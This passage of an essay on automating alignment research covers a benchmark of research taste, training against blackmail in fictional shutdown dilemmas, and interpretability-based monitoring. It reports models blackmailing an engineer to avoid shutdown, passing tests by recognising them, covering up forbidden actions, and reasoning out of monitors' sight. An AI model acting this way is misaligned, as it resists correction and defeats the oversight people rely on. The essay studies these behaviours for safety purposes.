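Part of the trouble seems to be a specific bias when models compare two answers to the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that compared answers to different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% describe the same test, it was right on only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs. On those pairs, models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. Developers may be able to fix a bias like this without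 improving models' judgement in general.

Commenters on LessWrong objected to how *TASTE* compared models with people. One pointed out that only the researchers had talked to each other, and that without those talks they did no better than chance either. The *TASTE* team agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another commenter calculated that each person had spent about ten minutes on a proposal, which is hardly enough for a considered opinion.

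These are good objections to ranking people above models. They don't help anyone who wants to automate the work, because if experts disagree this much, nobody has a reliable score for agents to improve. Experts can also agree and be wrong. If Soares is right that most of the field avoids the hard part of alignment, a model that learned the field's preferences would avoid it too.

### Why research with a score moves faster

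A benchmark score lets an agent with poor judgement succeed by trying many things. Suppose only 2% of an agent's ideas work. If it tries 150, there is a 95% chance that at least one works, and the agent can use the benchmark to find it. Without a benchmark, the agent has to work out which ideas are good by reasoning alone.

A knockout tournament shows how much harder this is. A judge compares 128 proposals in pairs, and the preferred proposal in each pair goes through to the next round. The best proposal has to win seven times to be chosen.

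| How often the judge is right | Chance that the best proposal wins |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.8% |
| 60% (Fable 5 on *TASTE*) | 2.8% |
| 77% (estimate for experts) | 16% |
| 100% (a reliable score) | 100% |

The real chances would probably be lower, because *TASTE* kept only pairs in which one proposal seemed clearly better. Repeating each comparison would help if the judge's mistakes were random, but it wouldn't correct a consistent bias.

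Weak-to-strong generalisation is an alignment problem on which progress can be measured with a score, the performance gap recovered. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that their agents outperformed human researchers on this problem.

Models seem weaker when they have to propose whole projects. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had agents read a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and write proposals, then compared these with papers published in that field in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents fell well short. They were better at finding directions people would pursue than at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts also compared proposals and papers without knowing which were which, and rated the proposals furthest behind on their expected chance of success.

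Developers can also train models on any task with a reliable score. The *TASTE* team expects AI companies to do this by default, so models would develop good judgement about measurable research first. The team is unsure how much of that judgement will carry over to research that only people can assess. It also doubts that training on one test judged by people would help much with others, because models would probably be much stronger by now if it did.

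High carry-over is not always good for safety. One LessWrong commenter worried that if the skill does carry over, Anthropic could use a test of safety judgement to improve its models' research taste in general, including their ability to build more powerful AI.

Even alignment problems that can be scored may become slow to work on. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each needed only half an hour of training. They warned that worse failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that observing one reliably may take many long runs. Feedback on capabilities is easier to get, so alignment could fall behind capabilities even while it improves.

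### Training on the test and training on reasons

Practising on problems that closely resemble the real one seems safest. Anthropic had a good opportunity to check this after it placed models in fictional dilemmas, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of trials. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training that might prevent this.

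Training a model on similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well improved the model's score on the test, but not its results in separate audits of its behaviour.

Training on good responses worked better when they included the reasons for good behaviour. According to Clauday's news summary *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses alone reduced the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%, while training on the same responses with ethical reasoning added reduced it to 3%.

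Kutasov and colleagues also tried training examples that looked much less like the test. In these, a user rather than the AI faces the dilemma and could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the model learns to give the user good advice. Clauday reports that 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that imitated the test. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

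The likely explanation is that a model trained on near-copies of a test can do well by learning what the test looks like. Advice to a stranger shares little with the blackmail story except the principle that makes the behaviour wrong, so a model trained on such advice has to learn something closer to that principle. A good practice problem therefore needs the same underlying difficulty as the real one, but if the two look too similar, success at the practice problem may not show that anyone has learned to handle that difficulty. A pathogen ban looks quite unlike an AI ban, but it is good practice only if the same things decide whether each succeeds.

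*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the study, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. The models may still behave badly in other situations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned cyberattacks by Claude and other AI systems on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

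### Monitoring models before fully explaining them

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, had mainly tried to explain neural networks completely by dividing them into understandable parts and describing how they work together. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

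The main reason was that people may soon be unable to notice misbehaviour by reading what a model writes. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers also need to predict how training will affect their next model, and to find out why their models misbehaved, which often depends on what a model was "thinking" at the time.

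The team conceded that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. But the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. They resemble the reporter in Christiano's diamond vault, which people could check only when they already knew the answer, so one of the hardest problems in alignment theory still affects practical monitoring.

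The older programme also had trouble carrying results over from simple cases to harder ones. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers discovered in 2023 that combinations of neurons could stand for concepts, and mapped many of these combinations in an artificially simple network. Over the next two years, methods that had worked on such networks failed on real language models. Teams that mapped the same model got different results. The maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies.

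A team at Google DeepMind had changed direction a year before Anthropic's announcement. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards working directly on problems that must be solved for AGI to go well. They wanted to choose problems that suited their skills and measure progress with experiments. On this view, the longer programme delays work on the problems that matter.

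Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made the best recent argument for the longer programme, shortly before Lindsey's update. Cammarata thought the field had misread the evidence as showing that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, about 90% of the units examined seemed to have one main function. If this is right, a full explanation may be much closer than researchers feared.

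Some people at OpenAI greeted the claim as a historic breakthrough, while several interpretability researchers thought it was merely fine. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considered it important work that would make some useful tasks easier, but saw no sign that interpretability was about to be solved. Knowing each neuron's main function is also far from knowing how millions of neurons together produce a decision to deceive somebody.

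Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* suggests that fully understanding a model would let developers weaken the parts responsible for cheating or deception, and observe its internal workings in near-perfect detail as it runs. But it also quotes a warning from Anthropic's Chris Olah that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

Lindsey's choice makes sense for anyone who thinks dangerous AI may be only a few years away, since an explanation found afterwards would be useless. Cammarata's result weakens this argument if it means the explanation could be found sooner. A correct theory of how networks represent concepts would also probably last longer than a monitor designed for one generation of models, which may stop working on the next. Anthropic's team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise, so it isn't relying entirely on the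 shorter programme.
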